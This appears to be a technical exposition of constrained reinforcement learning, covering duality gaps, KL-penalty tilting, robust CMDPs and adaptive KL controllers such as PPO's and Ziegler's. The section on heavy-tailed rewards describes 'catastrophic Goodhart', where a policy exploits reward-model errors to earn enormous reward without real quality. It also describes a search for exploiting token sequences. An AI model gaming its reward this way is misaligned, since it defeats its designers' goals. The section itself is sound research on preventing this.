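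Lu, Herman and Yu (2023) prove in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that, for an agent with several rewards, the set of returns achievable by policies that randomize but have no memory is convex. Researchers had long believed that the set was not convex, and blamed this when weighted sums of rewards missed good trade-offs. Because the set is convex, each efficient trade-off is optimal for some choice of weights. However, almost all weights select a corner of the set, which a deterministic policy can reach. A trade-off between two corners is optimal only if the weights are exactly right, and then all the trade-offs between those corners have the same weighted sum.

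Their running example has two states, two actions and two rewards. From the first state, three deterministic policies matter, and they earn the following discounted totals:

| Policy | First reward | Second reward | Selected when the second reward's weight is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12.5 | 2 | Below 1 |
| B | 6.5 | 8 | Between 1 and 5 |
| C | 4 | 8.5 | Above 5 |

Suppose a designer needs at least 5 of the second reward. The best policy earns 9.5 of the first reward and 5 of the second, halfway between A and B, by randomizing equally in one of the two states. The agent earns 2 of the second reward with a weight of 0.99 and 8 with a weight of 1.01. With a weight of exactly 1, the best policy ties with A, B and every other mixture of them.

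### The monitoring problem

A zero duality gap means only that the constrained problem and its dual have the same optimal value. The matching coefficients may not narrow down the designer's choice of policy at all.

Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give a three-state example in which an agent monitors two regions, R₁ and R₂. From the base R₀ it must go to R₁ or R₂, and from either region it can stay or return to base. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible at base. The time shares are undiscounted long-run averages.

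An optimal policy picks each of the agent's two available actions with probability 1/2, so the agent spends a third of its time in each state. This meets both requirements and leaves the largest possible share of time, 1/3, for the base.

Now replace the requirements with rewards. A minimum works like a budget with the sign reversed, so the coefficients are bonuses: λ₁ for each step in R₁ and λ₂ for each step in R₂, against a reward of 1 for each step at base. The agent's best response depends on which number is largest:

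- **Both bonuses below 1:** the agent returns to base whenever it can and spends half its time there. The regions share the other half, so at least one of them gets less than a third.
- **λ₁ above 1 and above λ₂:** the agent stays in R₁ forever.
- **λ₂ above 1 and above λ₁:** the agent stays in R₂ forever.
- **Both exactly 1:** every state pays the same, so every policy is optimal.

The bonuses that match the requirements are λ₁ = λ₂ = 1. Every policy then collects 1 per step, and subtracting a third of each bonus for the two requirements leaves 1/3. That equals the best possible share of time at base, so the duality gap is zero. No other bonuses match, because each extra percentage point of time in a region takes exactly one percentage point from the base. With these bonuses, every policy maximizes the Lagrangian, including one that stays in R₁ forever, so maximizing it doesn't determine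 how the agent should act.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues explain the failure in general terms. With no duality gap, every policy that solves the limited problem also maximizes the Lagrangian at the matching coefficients, but a policy that maximizes the Lagrangian may not solve the limited problem. Once the coefficients are fixed, maximizing the Lagrangian is a problem with a single reward, which always has a deterministic optimal policy. If the CMDP has only randomized optimal policies, that deterministic policy does not solve the limited problem.

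Szepesvári had made the same argument a year earlier and called the mistake the "scalarization fallacy". He uses rock-paper-scissors as an analogy. If Bob plays each move a third of the time, Alice can expect to break even with any strategy, including always playing rock. But if she always plays rock, Bob can switch to paper and win, and only an even mixture of moves prevents him from gaining by switching. Similarly, a CMDP policy must be a best response to the matching coefficients, and those coefficients must also minimize the Lagrangian for that policy, so that the two form a saddle point. In the monitoring problem, an agent that stays in R₁ fails the second condition, because raising λ₂ lowers its score without limit.

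Szepesvári concludes that Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis*, which holds that maximizing a single cumulative reward can express every goal, is limiting for problems with constraints. The mathematical result behind this conclusion is that, in general, no ordinary problem *with the same states and actions* is equivalent to the constrained one. The result does not rule out an equivalent problem with different states.

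### Carrying the coefficient in the state

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues take that option by treating the coefficients as part of what the agent observes, so its action depends on both its situation s and the current λ. In training, the agent practises with many values of λ and learns the best response to each. This is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem with a single reward.

Once deployed, the agent keeps the learned policy, and a simple rule keeps changing λ. After every T₀ steps, the rule compares the average time in each region with the requirement:

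λᵢ ← max(0, λᵢ − η·(average of rᵢ − required amount))

The step size η sets how fast the coefficients change. The coefficient λ₁ tracks how far the agent has fallen behind in R₁. If the agent has neglected R₁, λ₁ rises until staying there becomes the best response. Once the agent has caught up, λ₁ falls and the agent goes back to base.

The coefficients never settle, and no single policy in the sequence solves the problem. But Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the long-run averages over the whole sequence meet the requirements with probability one, assuming that rewards are bounded, measurements are unbiased and some policy meets every requirement with room to spare. The average return falls short of the best possible by at most an amount proportional to η.

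They also tested the method on a larger task, in which an agent moved around a square with four regions and had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in them, respectively. All 100 runs of 200,000 steps met the requirements. However, the task had no other objective, so it didn't measure how much return the agent gives up to meet them.

The method suits long-running tasks where someone can measure the costs after deployment. Its guarantee covers only the long-run average, so it offers little assurance for a task the agent performs once.

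### Getting one policy out

Another remedy is to save the policies from every stage of training and draw one at random for each run. The average over these policies approximately meets the limit, for the same reason that the coin-tossing factory does. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) object in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that storing the policies takes a lot of memory and that any single policy drawn may violate the limit badly.

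They prefer to remove the ties by adding a small bonus τ for *entropy*, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its choices. With the bonus, each λ has a single best policy, so the dual function becomes smooth, and the algorithm can use its slope to measure how far that policy is from the limit. They prove that the final policy, not just an average over training, comes close to the best return while nearly meeting the limits.

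Suppose the factory agent no longer has the weak day plan and can only stay shut or run round the clock, with a limit of 4 tonnes. Without the bonus, emissions drop from 10 tonnes to zero as λ passes 1. With the bonus at τ = 1, the probability of running round the clock falls gradually as λ rises. At λ ≈ 1.04 it is 40%, so expected emissions meet the 4-tonne limit. Raising λ by a further 0.01 cuts expected emissions by about a quarter of a tonne.

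A smaller bonus distorts the original problem less but makes emissions somewhat more sensitive to the coefficient again. With τ = 0.1, raising the coefficient by the same 0.01 above its matching value cuts emissions by about 2 tonnes. Lu, Herman and Yu fix their corner problem similarly, by adding a strongly concave function of the action probabilities to every reward. A KL penalty also rounds off the frontier, so a language model trained with one usually avoids these ties.

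### Limits that bring the gap back

The zero-gap proof works because return and cost are both linear in one occupancy measure. Some sensible limits are not.

A designer might want to limit the worst moment of a run instead of the total cost. The occupancy measure doesn't contain enough information for this. Breaking two vases on half of all runs can produce the same discounted totals as breaking one vase on every run, even though half the runs in the first case have no broken vases. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) proves that problems with such peak limits can have a duality gap even when Slater's condition holds and there are only two states. Earlier methods had applied Lagrangians to these limits without a proof that the gap was zero.

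Uncertain dynamics cause a similar problem. Engineers often train a robot in a simulator and then run it in a world that behaves slightly differently. A *robust CMDP* therefore considers a set of possible dynamics. The agent must meet the cost limit under the dynamics that are worst for cost, and its return is measured under the dynamics that are worst for return. Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024), in *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form*, point out that these two worst cases can differ. The Lagrangian then combines return and cost totals from different environments, and no single occupancy measure describes them both.

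*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a counterexample with two states, here called home and away. At home, the agent can stay or try to leave. An attempt to leave fails with probability p, which can be anything from 0.25 to 0.75. From away, the agent always goes back home on the next step. The return is the discounted time at home, the requirement is a minimum discounted time away, and the discount factor is 0.5. The worst case for the return is p = 0.25, when attempts to leave usually succeed, and the worst case for the requirement is p = 0.75, when they usually fail.

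The published calculation sets the required time away to 1 and reports a gap of 21/22. That figure can't be right, because no policy can guarantee a time away above 2/9 in the worst case. With a requirement of 1/9, the paper's own formulas still leave a gap of 3/110 (about 0.027) between the best return, 1.7, and the lowest dual value, 19/11 (about 1.727). For a requirement ρ, the best return is (2 − ρ)/(1 + ρ), which is convex in ρ, so the frontier is not concave.

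Suppose the agent tosses a coin at the start of each run to choose between always staying and always trying to leave. This mixture meets the requirement of 1/9 and returns 19/11. In an ordinary CMDP, some single policy would have the same occupancy measure and do equally well. Here, no single policy matches the mixture under both dynamics. The matching policy tries to leave with probability 8/19 when p = 0.25 and 8/17 when p = 0.75, and the agent has to choose without knowing which p it will face. Of the two, only 8/17 meets the requirement in its worst case, and it returns 1.7, less than the mixture.

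Allowing the coin removes the duality gap. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality*, prove that strong duality holds under Slater's condition if the agent draws a deterministic policy at the start of each run and the designer averages the worst-case values of the policies it might draw. Ma and colleagues reply that this changes the problem, since the agent in a CMDP can normally randomize at every step, and the resulting policy is evaluated as a whole. Both results are correct for the policies they allow. In the example, though, the coin keeps the agent at home in half of all runs.

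A gap of 0.027 is less than 2% of the return, but one small example can't show how large gaps are in practice. Computation may be the bigger obstacle. Kitamura and colleagues proposed an algorithm that avoids the Lagrangian and claimed that it always finds a nearly optimal policy for a robust CMDP. They later withdrew that guarantee in an erratum and reported that finding such a policy is NP-hard, even when the dynamics can vary independently for each state and action.

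## How does a KL budget turn into a KL coefficient?

In the factory and monitoring problems, a coefficient could match the budget and still let the agent exceed it. With a KL penalty, each positive β has exactly one best policy, and a short formula gives that policy. Finding the β that matches a KL budget then means solving for one unknown.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

Start with a single prompt. The reference policy gives answer y with probability π₀(y), and the answer earns a reward r(y). The policy with the highest average reward minus β times KL is

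π_β(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z(β)

Here Z(β) = E₀[exp(r/β)] is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference's answers. Dividing by it makes the new probabilities sum to 1. Statisticians call this reweighting *exponential tilting*. If one answer's reward is 1 higher than another's, tilting multiplies the ratio of its probability to the other's by exp(1/β), or about 7.4 when β = 0.5. Answers with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities, and any answer with zero probability under the reference stays at zero.

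To see why no other policy does as well, take any policy π and put the formula into KL(π‖π_β). Rearranging gives

E_π[r] − β·KL(π‖π₀) = β·ln Z(β) − β·KL(π‖π_β)

The left-hand side is the penalized score of π. Only the last term on the right depends on π. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so π_β scores β·ln Z(β) and every other policy scores less.

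### From the budget to the coefficient

The Lagrangian for a KL budget ε is the average reward minus β·(KL − ε). Its maximum over policies is the best penalized score plus βε, so the dual function is

g(β) = βε + β·ln E₀[exp(r/β)]

Its slope is

g′(β) = ε − KL(π_β‖π₀)

The derivative of β·ln Z(β) is ln Z(β) − E_β[r]/β, where E_β is the average over answers drawn from π_β. The log-ratio of π_β to the reference is r/β − ln Z(β), so its average under π_β, the KL divergence, is the negative of this derivative. When the KL divergence exceeds the budget, increasing β lowers g. The minimum of g is where the KL divergence equals the budget.

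Abdolmaleki, Springenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation*, derived this dual for controlling simulated robots, using an estimate of each action's long-run value instead of the reward. They preferred a budget because the scale of the reward is arbitrary. Their algorithm minimizes the dual repeatedly throughout training.

The KL of the best policy changes with β at the rate −Var_β(r)/β³, where Var_β(r) is the variance of the reward among that policy's answers. This rate is negative unless every answer the reference can give earns the same reward. Outside that case, KL falls strictly as β rises, so no two coefficients give the same KL.

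KL approaches zero as β grows. As β shrinks towards zero, the policy concentrates on the answers with the highest reward. If the reference policy gives those answers a total probability of p, KL approaches ln(1/p), which is the largest useful budget. Every budget between zero and ln(1/p) matches exactly one coefficient, and each coefficient determines how much KL the policy uses. Slater's condition holds for any positive budget because the reference policy has a KL of zero.

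Some rewards have no maximum, and so no largest useful budget. If rewards under the reference policy are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, tilting the policy raises the average reward by σ²/β and uses σ²/(2β²) nats of KL. A budget of ε nats therefore corresponds to β = σ/√(2ε). Ziegler and colleagues scaled their rewards to a variance of 1 and aimed for 8 nats in one set of runs. If the rewards for each prompt were normally distributed with that variance, the corresponding β would be 0.25, and the average reward would rise by 4 standard deviations.

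### An agent that succeeds one time in ten

Suppose a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, and the reference policy is right 10% of the time, so its odds of success are 1 to 9. Tilting multiplies these odds by exp(1/β), so reaching a 50% success rate requires exp(1/β) = 9, or β = 1/ln 9.

| Success rate | KL from the reference (nats) | Matching β |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.044 | 1.233 |
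| 50% | 0.511 | 0.455 |
| 90% | 1.758 | 0.228 |
| 99% | 2.225 | 0.147 |
| 100% | 2.303 | 0 |

β should equal the shadow price, the extra success per extra nat, and at 50% it does. Going from 49% to 50% costs 0.0218 nats, a rate of 0.459 per nat. Going from 50% to 51% costs 0.0222 nats, a rate of 0.451. The matching β of 0.455 lies between them.

The KL coefficient falls as the KL budget grows. Raising the success rate from 10% to 50% takes about half a nat, while raising it from 50% to 90% takes about another 1.25 nats. At ln 10, or 2.303 nats, the agent always succeeds, so a larger budget gains nothing and its coefficient is zero.

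At β = 0 there are ties again, because every policy that always succeeds is optimal, including one that gives the same correct answer every time. If the reference gives that answer once in a thousand tries, the KL is ln 1000, or 6.9 nats. With a tiny positive β, the agent keeps the reference's mixture of correct answers, and the KL is at most 2.303 nats.

### Finding the coefficient from samples

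The KL of the tilted policy is itself an average over the reference's behaviour:

KL(π_β‖π₀) = E₀[(r/β)·exp(r/β)] / Z(β) − ln Z(β)

So anyone with scored samples from the reference can find the matching β without training a policy for each candidate value. *Trust-PCL* (Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues, 2017) did this for simulated robots, using a slightly older copy of the policy as the reference. It estimates the KL from the last 100 episodes and searches for the coefficient that brings it closest to the budget. It repeats the search during training because the rewards change as the robot improves. It also multiplies the budget by the average episode length, because longer episodes accumulate more KL.

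The sample size limits the budgets this method can handle. In the extreme case, tilting puts all the weight on the best of N sampled episodes, which gives an estimated KL of ln N. With 100 episodes, the estimate can't exceed 4.6 nats, however small β is, so the search can't find a β that matches a budget of 8 nats, even if the true policy could use it.

### One coefficient for many prompts

Language model training normally uses one β for all prompts, so each prompt has its own tilted policy with the same β. By Everett's theorem, the combined policy is optimal for a budget on the *average* KL across prompts, but it is generally not optimal under a separate limit for each prompt.

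Take three equally common prompts on which the reference succeeds 1%, 10% and 90% of the time. With β = 0.455 the average KL is 0.228 nats. The table compares this with a limit of 0.228 nats on every prompt:

| Reference succeeds | Success with β = 0.455 | KL used with β = 0.455 | Success with a limit per prompt | β that matches the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 0.106 | 13% | 0.37 |
| 10% | 50% | 0.511 | 35% | 0.63 |
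| 90% | 99% | 0.066 | 100% | 0 |
| Average | 52% | 0.228 | 49% | |

With a single β, the agent uses more than twice the average KL on the middle prompt, where an extra nat helps most. The average success rate is higher than with separate limits, partly because the agent can't use half of the limit on the easiest prompt. A designer who uses KL to keep every answer close to the reference may still prefer separate limits.

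For an average budget, the dual function averages the logarithms over prompts:

g(β) = βε + β·E_x[ln E₀[exp(r/β)]]

The logarithm has to come before the average over prompts, because the reverse order would describe an agent that can also change which prompts it receives, and so raise its reward by choosing easy ones. Abdolmaleki and colleagues make the same distinction between their method and an older one that tilts the joint distribution of states and actions.

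Each limit needs its own multiplier. *TROLL* (2025) limits the KL of each token's distribution and solves a small dual problem for each token. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) uses a different multiplier for each training example, though its limits apply to the gap between the probabilities of preferred and rejected answers instead of KL. *ARES* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025), which covers models that reason about text and images, sets separate KL budgets for easy, medium and hard problems.

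### Problems with many steps

A language model writes its answer token by token, but adding a given token to a text always produces the same new text. We can therefore treat the whole answer as a single action and apply the tilting formula to it directly.

This shortcut fails in a random environment. If an agent bets on a coin, tilting the probabilities of whole episodes would make the coin land in its favour more often, which the agent cannot control. Nachum and colleagues therefore assume a deterministic environment. They also assume a fixed starting state and no discounting. They found that the method still worked well in experiments that did not meet all of these assumptions.

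The general case uses the occupancy measure ρ(s, a). Averaged over the states that the policy visits, the KL is

K(ρ) = Σ ρ(s, a) · ln[π(a|s)/π₀(a|s)]

The policy π in the logarithm depends on ρ, so K is not linear in ρ and the zero-gap proof for ordinary costs doesn't directly apply. The proof still works if K is convex, meaning that the KL of a blend of two occupancy measures is never more than the same blend of their KL values. Blending the optimal occupancy measures for two budgets then gives one within the same blend of the budgets, so the frontier is concave.

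Neu, Gómez and Jonsson (2017) prove in *A Unified View of Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes* that K is convex when there are finitely many states and actions. They show that the gap at ρ between K and its tangent plane at another occupancy measure ρ′ equals the KL divergence between the policies of ρ and ρ′, averaged over states with the weights given by ρ. This average can't be negative, so K never drops below any of its tangent planes, and a smooth function with that property is convex.

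Their proof is for long-run averages and assumes that each policy settles into a single distribution over states, but they note that it extends to discounted problems. The reference must give every action a positive probability, or K can be infinite. *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that the set of occupancy measures is also convex in problems with continuous states and actions.

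The weights in K must come from the policy under evaluation. Some algorithms instead weight the KL by the states that an older policy visited. The resulting KL is convex in the action probabilities but generally not in ρ.

The best policy is still a tilted reference, but the exponent changes:

π_β(a|s) ∝ π₀(a|s) · exp(A(s, a)/β)

The *advantage* A(s, a) is how much the value of taking action a in state s exceeds the overall value of s, counting later rewards and later KL penalties. The agent therefore reweights its own action probabilities without changing the environment's randomness.

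### Smoothing the effect of a cost coefficient

A KL penalty also smooths the effect of an ordinary cost's coefficient, as the entropy bonus did for the factory. If the agent maximizes reward minus λ times cost minus β times KL, the tilt uses r − λc in place of r. For a single prompt, expected cost then changes with λ at the rate −Var(c)/β, where Var(c) is the variance of the cost among the agent's own answers. This rate is finite as long as costs are bounded, so expected cost no longer jumps as λ changes.

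Suppose the original factory has a limit of 7 tonnes, and the reference picks each of the three plans on a third of days. With β = 1, the agent emits 7 tonnes on average when λ ≈ 0.78. The smoothing keeps the factory shut on 6% of days and lowers profit to 7.4 a day, compared with 7.5 for the best coin toss.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, use this smoothness to make language models safer. They maximize a helpfulness score minus β times KL and require the average safety score to beat the reference's by a margin b. Since this is a minimum, λ is a bonus. Many earlier methods alternate between training the model and adjusting λ, which is expensive for large models. Huang and colleagues find λ first:

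1. Sample answers from the reference model and score each for helpfulness r and safety.
2. Let h be an answer's safety score minus the required average. Choose the λ ≥ 0 that minimizes β·E_x[ln E₀[exp((r + λh)/β)]].
3. Train the model once, with λ times the safety score added to the helpfulness score.

The slope of the function in step 2 is the average of h under the tilted policy, so the designer can compute it for any λ by reweighting the stored answers, without more training. The function's curvature is the average variance of the safety score divided by β. If safety scores vary between answers to the same prompt, and some policy exceeds the required margin, the matching λ is unique. The designer can also reuse the stored scores for other margins and values of β.

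In their main test, Huang and colleagues collected 128 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from a 7-billion-parameter model. They computed λ for eight margins from −1.4 to 5.4 and trained a model for each. The measured safety improvements were close to the predicted ones. The same scoring models supplied both the predictions and the measurements, so this tests the calculation of λ more than how safe people would find the answers. They also had GPT-4 Turbo compare the answers, and higher values of λ again tended to give safer but less helpful models.

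If no scoring models exist, the method first trains two extra language models, one on helpfulness preferences and one on safety preferences, and uses their log-ratios to the reference model as scores. It can represent a KL divergence of at most 4.9 nats from the reference model, because it samples 128 answers per prompt.

Two later papers keep the one-dimensional search. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) estimates the rewards from existing preference data and bounds how much the estimation errors can change the dual function and its slope. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) applies the same tilt when the model generates answers.

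The formula describes the best policy among all distributions over answers, and a neural network can only approximate it. *ConstrainedSQL* (2025), which trains models to write database queries, proves that the duality gap depends mainly on how closely the network can reproduce an arbitrary policy. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) notes that practical methods usually go back to alternating updates of the policy and λ.

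### Rewards with heavy tails

All these formulas need Z(β), the average of exp(r/β), to be finite. It always is when rewards are bounded. But it is infinite for every β when the reward distribution is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of a reward above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. There is then no tilted policy and no matching coefficient.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that with such rewards a policy can reach any average reward while keeping its KL from the reference as close to zero as you like. Such a policy almost always behaves like the reference, but very occasionally produces an answer with an enormous reward.

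For example, suppose the reference policy's reward exceeds x with probability 1/x² for any x above 1, so its average reward is 2. An agent can raise its average by 10 by scoring above 10,000 once in 2,000 tries, which takes a KL divergence of about 0.005 nats. Scoring above a million once in 200,000 tries gives the same gain with about 0.00007 nats. The frontier therefore jumps from 2 at a budget of zero to infinity at any positive budget, and it has no slope that could serve as the KL coefficient.

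Exponential tails are a borderline case, which Kwa and colleagues count as light. If the probability of a reward above x is exp(−x), Z(β) is finite only for β above 1. Every KL budget still has a matching coefficient, but it is always above 1. A budget of 0.3 nats matches β = 2, and a budget of 7.6 nats matches β = 1.1. At β = 1, the penalized problem has no solution.

Kwa and colleagues mainly study what happens to true quality, the designer's real goal. They model the reward as true quality plus an error. If the errors are heavy-tailed and true quality is not, a policy with very low KL can earn an enormous reward while its true quality stays close to the reference's. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being useful once it becomes a target. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, weakening the penalty improves true quality.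 They add that independence probably fails in practice, so a KL penalty gives no general protection even with light tails.

To look for heavy tails, they studied two open reward models with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Most of the score distributions looked light-tailed, though one result on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the highest-scoring one in 1% of answers would have required a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, so it can't rule out better exploits.

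A model with a limited context length has only finitely many inputs, so its rewards are bounded and Z(β) is finite. A coefficient that matches the budget then exists, but it may be far from the usual range. Suppose ordinary answers score about 0 and a one-in-a-million answer scores 1,000 because of a flaw in the reward model. The best policy gives that answer 2% of the time and uses 0.19 nats of KL at β = 100, but gives it 95% of the time and uses 12.8 nats at β = 60.

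Clipping the reward to a fixed range avoids the problem but can remove useful incentives. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose profits really are heavy-tailed. Clipped rewards would give it no incentive to increase its largest gains or reduce its largest losses.

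## How do adaptive controllers find the coefficient during training?

Huang and colleagues could compute λ before training because a short formula gives the best policy under a KL penalty. Most designers have no such formula, so they can't know the cost of a robot's best policy at λ = 2 until they have trained it, and a full training run for every candidate λ takes a lot of compute. An adaptive controller instead changes the coefficient while the agent learns, raising it when the cost or KL is over the budget and lowering it when it is under.

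### Dual ascent

The matching coefficient is where the dual function g(λ) is lowest, so a designer can find it by moving λ downhill. One measurement gives the slope. Let π_k be the best policy for the current coefficient λ_k. At any other coefficient λ, g(λ) is at least as high as the Lagrangian of π_k, so

g(λ) ≥ J(π_k) − λ·(C(π_k) − d) = g(λ_k) − (λ − λ_k)·(C(π_k) − d)

The right-hand side is a straight line with slope d − C(π_k). It touches g at λ_k and never rises above it. Such a slope is a *subgradient*. It equals the ordinary slope where g is smooth, and it exists even at a kink. A step of size η against it gives the update

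λ ← max(0, λ + η·(C(π_k) − d))

This is the same rule that Calvo-Fullana and colleagues applied after deployment, but here it runs during training. Taking the maximum with zero keeps the coefficient λ from becoming negative, because a negative λ would reward the agent for incurring cost. The rule can be applied without working out how the policy would respond to a different λ.

Suppose the original factory has a limit of 7 tonnes and the controller has a step size of 0.1. At λ = 0 the factory runs round the clock and emits 10 tonnes, 3 over the limit, so λ rises to 0.3, then 0.6, then 0.9. At 0.9 the factory runs only by day and emits 4 tonnes, so λ falls back to 0.6. From then on λ alternates between 0.6 and 0.9, on either side of the matching value of 5/6, and emissions alternate between 10 and 4 tonnes, averaging the limit of 7.

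Papers call this update both ascent and descent. Optimization texts usually minimize a cost, which makes the dual a function to maximize, so the update is an ascent step. Reinforcement learning maximizes a return, so the dual is a function to minimize and the same update is a descent step. Paternain and colleagues use both words, with an algorithm called "dualDescent" that has a line for "the dual ascent step".

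### When each policy is only nearly the best

Training a neural network doesn't maximize the Lagrangian exactly, so Paternain and colleagues assume that, for every λ, the learning algorithm finds a policy whose Lagrangian is within δ of the maximum. The measured violation still gives a line that never rises above g, but at that λ the line can be up to δ below g instead of touching it.

Their convergence theorem follows from tracking the distance to the best coefficient λ*. With one budget, each update satisfies

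(λ_{k+1} − λ*)² ≤ (λ_k − λ*)² − 2η·[g(λ_k) − g(λ*) − δ] + η²B

where B is an upper limit on the squared violation. As long as g(λ_k) is more than ηB/2 + δ + ω above its minimum, for some chosen accuracy ω, each step cuts the squared distance by at least 2ηω. A squared distance can't become negative, so this can go on for at most (λ₀ − λ*)²/(2ηω) steps. After that many steps, at the latest, some λ_k has brought g to within ηB/2 + δ + ω of its minimum.

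In the factory, the minimum of g is 7.5. Both plans differ from the limit by 3 tonnes, so B can be 9 and ηB/2 is 0.45. At λ = 0.9, g is 7.7, which is within 0.45 of the minimum. One step later, at λ = 0.6, g is 8.2, which is too far from the minimum unless ω is large. The theorem guarantees that λ gets close, but not that it stays there.

The guarantee also bounds the value of the dual function, not the cost of any policy. In the monitoring problem, the agent could stay in one region forever even if the bonuses were exactly right. The guarantee also depends on δ, which nobody can measure for a large network without knowing the best policy.

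Paternain and colleagues tested the algorithm on a grid small enough that the best policy is easy to find. The agent has to reach a goal by crossing one of two bridges. The shorter route uses an unsafe bridge, which the agent must avoid with 99% probability. The duality gap effectively vanished when a shortest-path algorithm found the exact best policy for each λ. The gap shrank more slowly and settled near zero when the agent took a single learning step for each λ. In both cases the agent learned to take the safe bridge.

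### Two time scales

Training the policy to convergence before each change in the multiplier λ would require a complete training run per update, so most algorithms for large-scale training update both together but change λ more slowly. The policy then has time to adapt before λ moves far, which keeps its cost close to that of the best policy for the current λ. Paternain and colleagues note that earlier convergence proofs rely on this difference in speed to treat λ as constant while analysing the policy.

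How much slower the multiplier should be depends on how quickly the policy learns, which varies between tasks and during training. If λ moves too fast, it responds to the costs of a policy that is still adapting to an earlier λ. If it moves too slowly, training may end before λ gets close to the matching value.

### PPO doubles or halves β

The best-known KL controller was introduced without any mention of duality. It comes from proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm that improves a policy in many small updates. Each update uses data collected by the previous policy, so it becomes unreliable if the new policy differs too much from the old one. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) considered penalizing the KL divergence between the two policies, with a coefficient β. They found that no fixed β was good enough, because the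 right value differs between problems and can change during training on a single problem.

So they chose a target KL for each update and adjusted β after measuring the result:

- If the KL is more than 1.5 times the target, double β.
- If the KL is less than the target divided by 1.5, halve β.
- Otherwise, leave β alone.

"Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms" reports that the numbers 1.5 and 2 were chosen by rule of thumb and that the algorithm is not very sensitive to them. The initial β also didn't matter much in practice, since ten doublings or halvings are enough to change it about a thousandfold.

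The test used seven simulated robot tasks with three runs each, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. With adaptive β, the average scores were 0.68, 0.74 and 0.71 for targets of 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03 nats. With fixed β, they ranged from 0.62 at β = 0.3 to 0.72 at β = 3. The controller's advantage is small, and the results have no error bars. Another method, which *clips* the ratio of new to old action probabilities to remove the incentive to push it far from 1, scored 0.82.

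Clipping became the standard form of PPO, but the doubling rule is still used. *Beyond Importance Sampling* (2026) uses it with a target of 0.02 nats and keeps β between 0.01 and 5.

### Ziegler's controller changes β by at most 2%

When Ziegler and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, they wanted to control its total drift from the original model. Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended with quite different KL divergences, which made the models hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore fixed the KL, at 6 nats for descriptive writing and 10 for positive sentiment, and let β vary:

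e = (KL − target)/target, clipped to between −0.2 and 0.2

β ← β·(1 + 0.1·e)

The clip limits the change in β to 2% per update. With a target of 10 nats, a KL of 12 and a KL of 100 both raise β by 2%. At that rate, doubling β takes about 35 updates and raising it tenfold takes about 116. This is slow compared with PPO's rule, but a run of 2 million texts in batches of 1,024 has almost 2,000 updates.

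The example of the agent that initially succeeds one time in ten illustrates how β changes during training. The agent's KL target is 0.511 nats, which corresponds to β = 0.455 and a success rate of 50%. Suppose β starts at 1 and the agent finds the best policy for the current β before each update.

| Updates | β | Success rate | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 23% | 0.073 |
| 10 | 0.817 | 27% | 0.120 |
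| 20 | 0.668 | 33% | 0.199 |
| 30 | 0.545 | 41% | 0.329 |
| 35 | 0.493 | 46% | 0.422 |
| 40 | 0.465 | 49% | 0.484 |
| 50 | 0.456 | 50% | 0.509 |

For the first 35 updates the KL is more than 20% below the target, so β falls by the full 2% each time. After that the steps shrink with the error, and each one closes roughly a quarter of the remaining distance.

PPO's rule would halve β once, to 0.5, and then leave it unchanged. The KL would be 0.408 nats, which is 20% below the target but within the rule's tolerance. Any β between about 0.38 and 0.54 would keep the KL within that tolerance.

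Later papers have changed the update rule. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) replaces the factor of 0.1 with 0.2, so β can double in 18 updates. *PowerGenie* (2026), which trains a language model to design power converters, multiplies β by exp(α·(KL − target)), where α sets how fast β changes, and keeps β between a minimum and a maximum.

### Are these controllers dual ascent?

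*KLip-PPO* (2026) describes PPO's adjustment of β as "a dual gradient step". This is partly right, because both KL controllers move β in the same direction as dual ascent, and Ziegler's stops changing β only where the KL equals the target, which is also where the dual function is lowest.

Ziegler's rule multiplies β by a factor, while dual ascent adds to it, but the difference is minor. When KL is within 20% of its target, the rule adds 0.1·β·(KL − target)/target to β, which is exactly dual ascent with a step size of 0.1·β/target. Outside that range, the rule clips the error, which makes the step smaller but doesn't change its direction.

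Updating β by multiplication has the advantage that the controller no longer depends on the scale of the reward. In the example, plain dual ascent with η = 0.1 takes β from 1 to 0.51 in 15 updates, while Ziegler's controller takes 33. If the rewards are ten times larger, the matching β is 4.55. Starting from β = 10, Ziegler's controller still takes 33 updates to cover the same proportion of the way, but plain dual ascent takes over 150.

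Multiplicative updates can never bring β to zero, which is the right value when the budget doesn't bind. Limits on β can cause further problems. A floor of 0.01 always penalizes the agent for KL, and a ceiling of 5 may leave it over the target however long training lasts.

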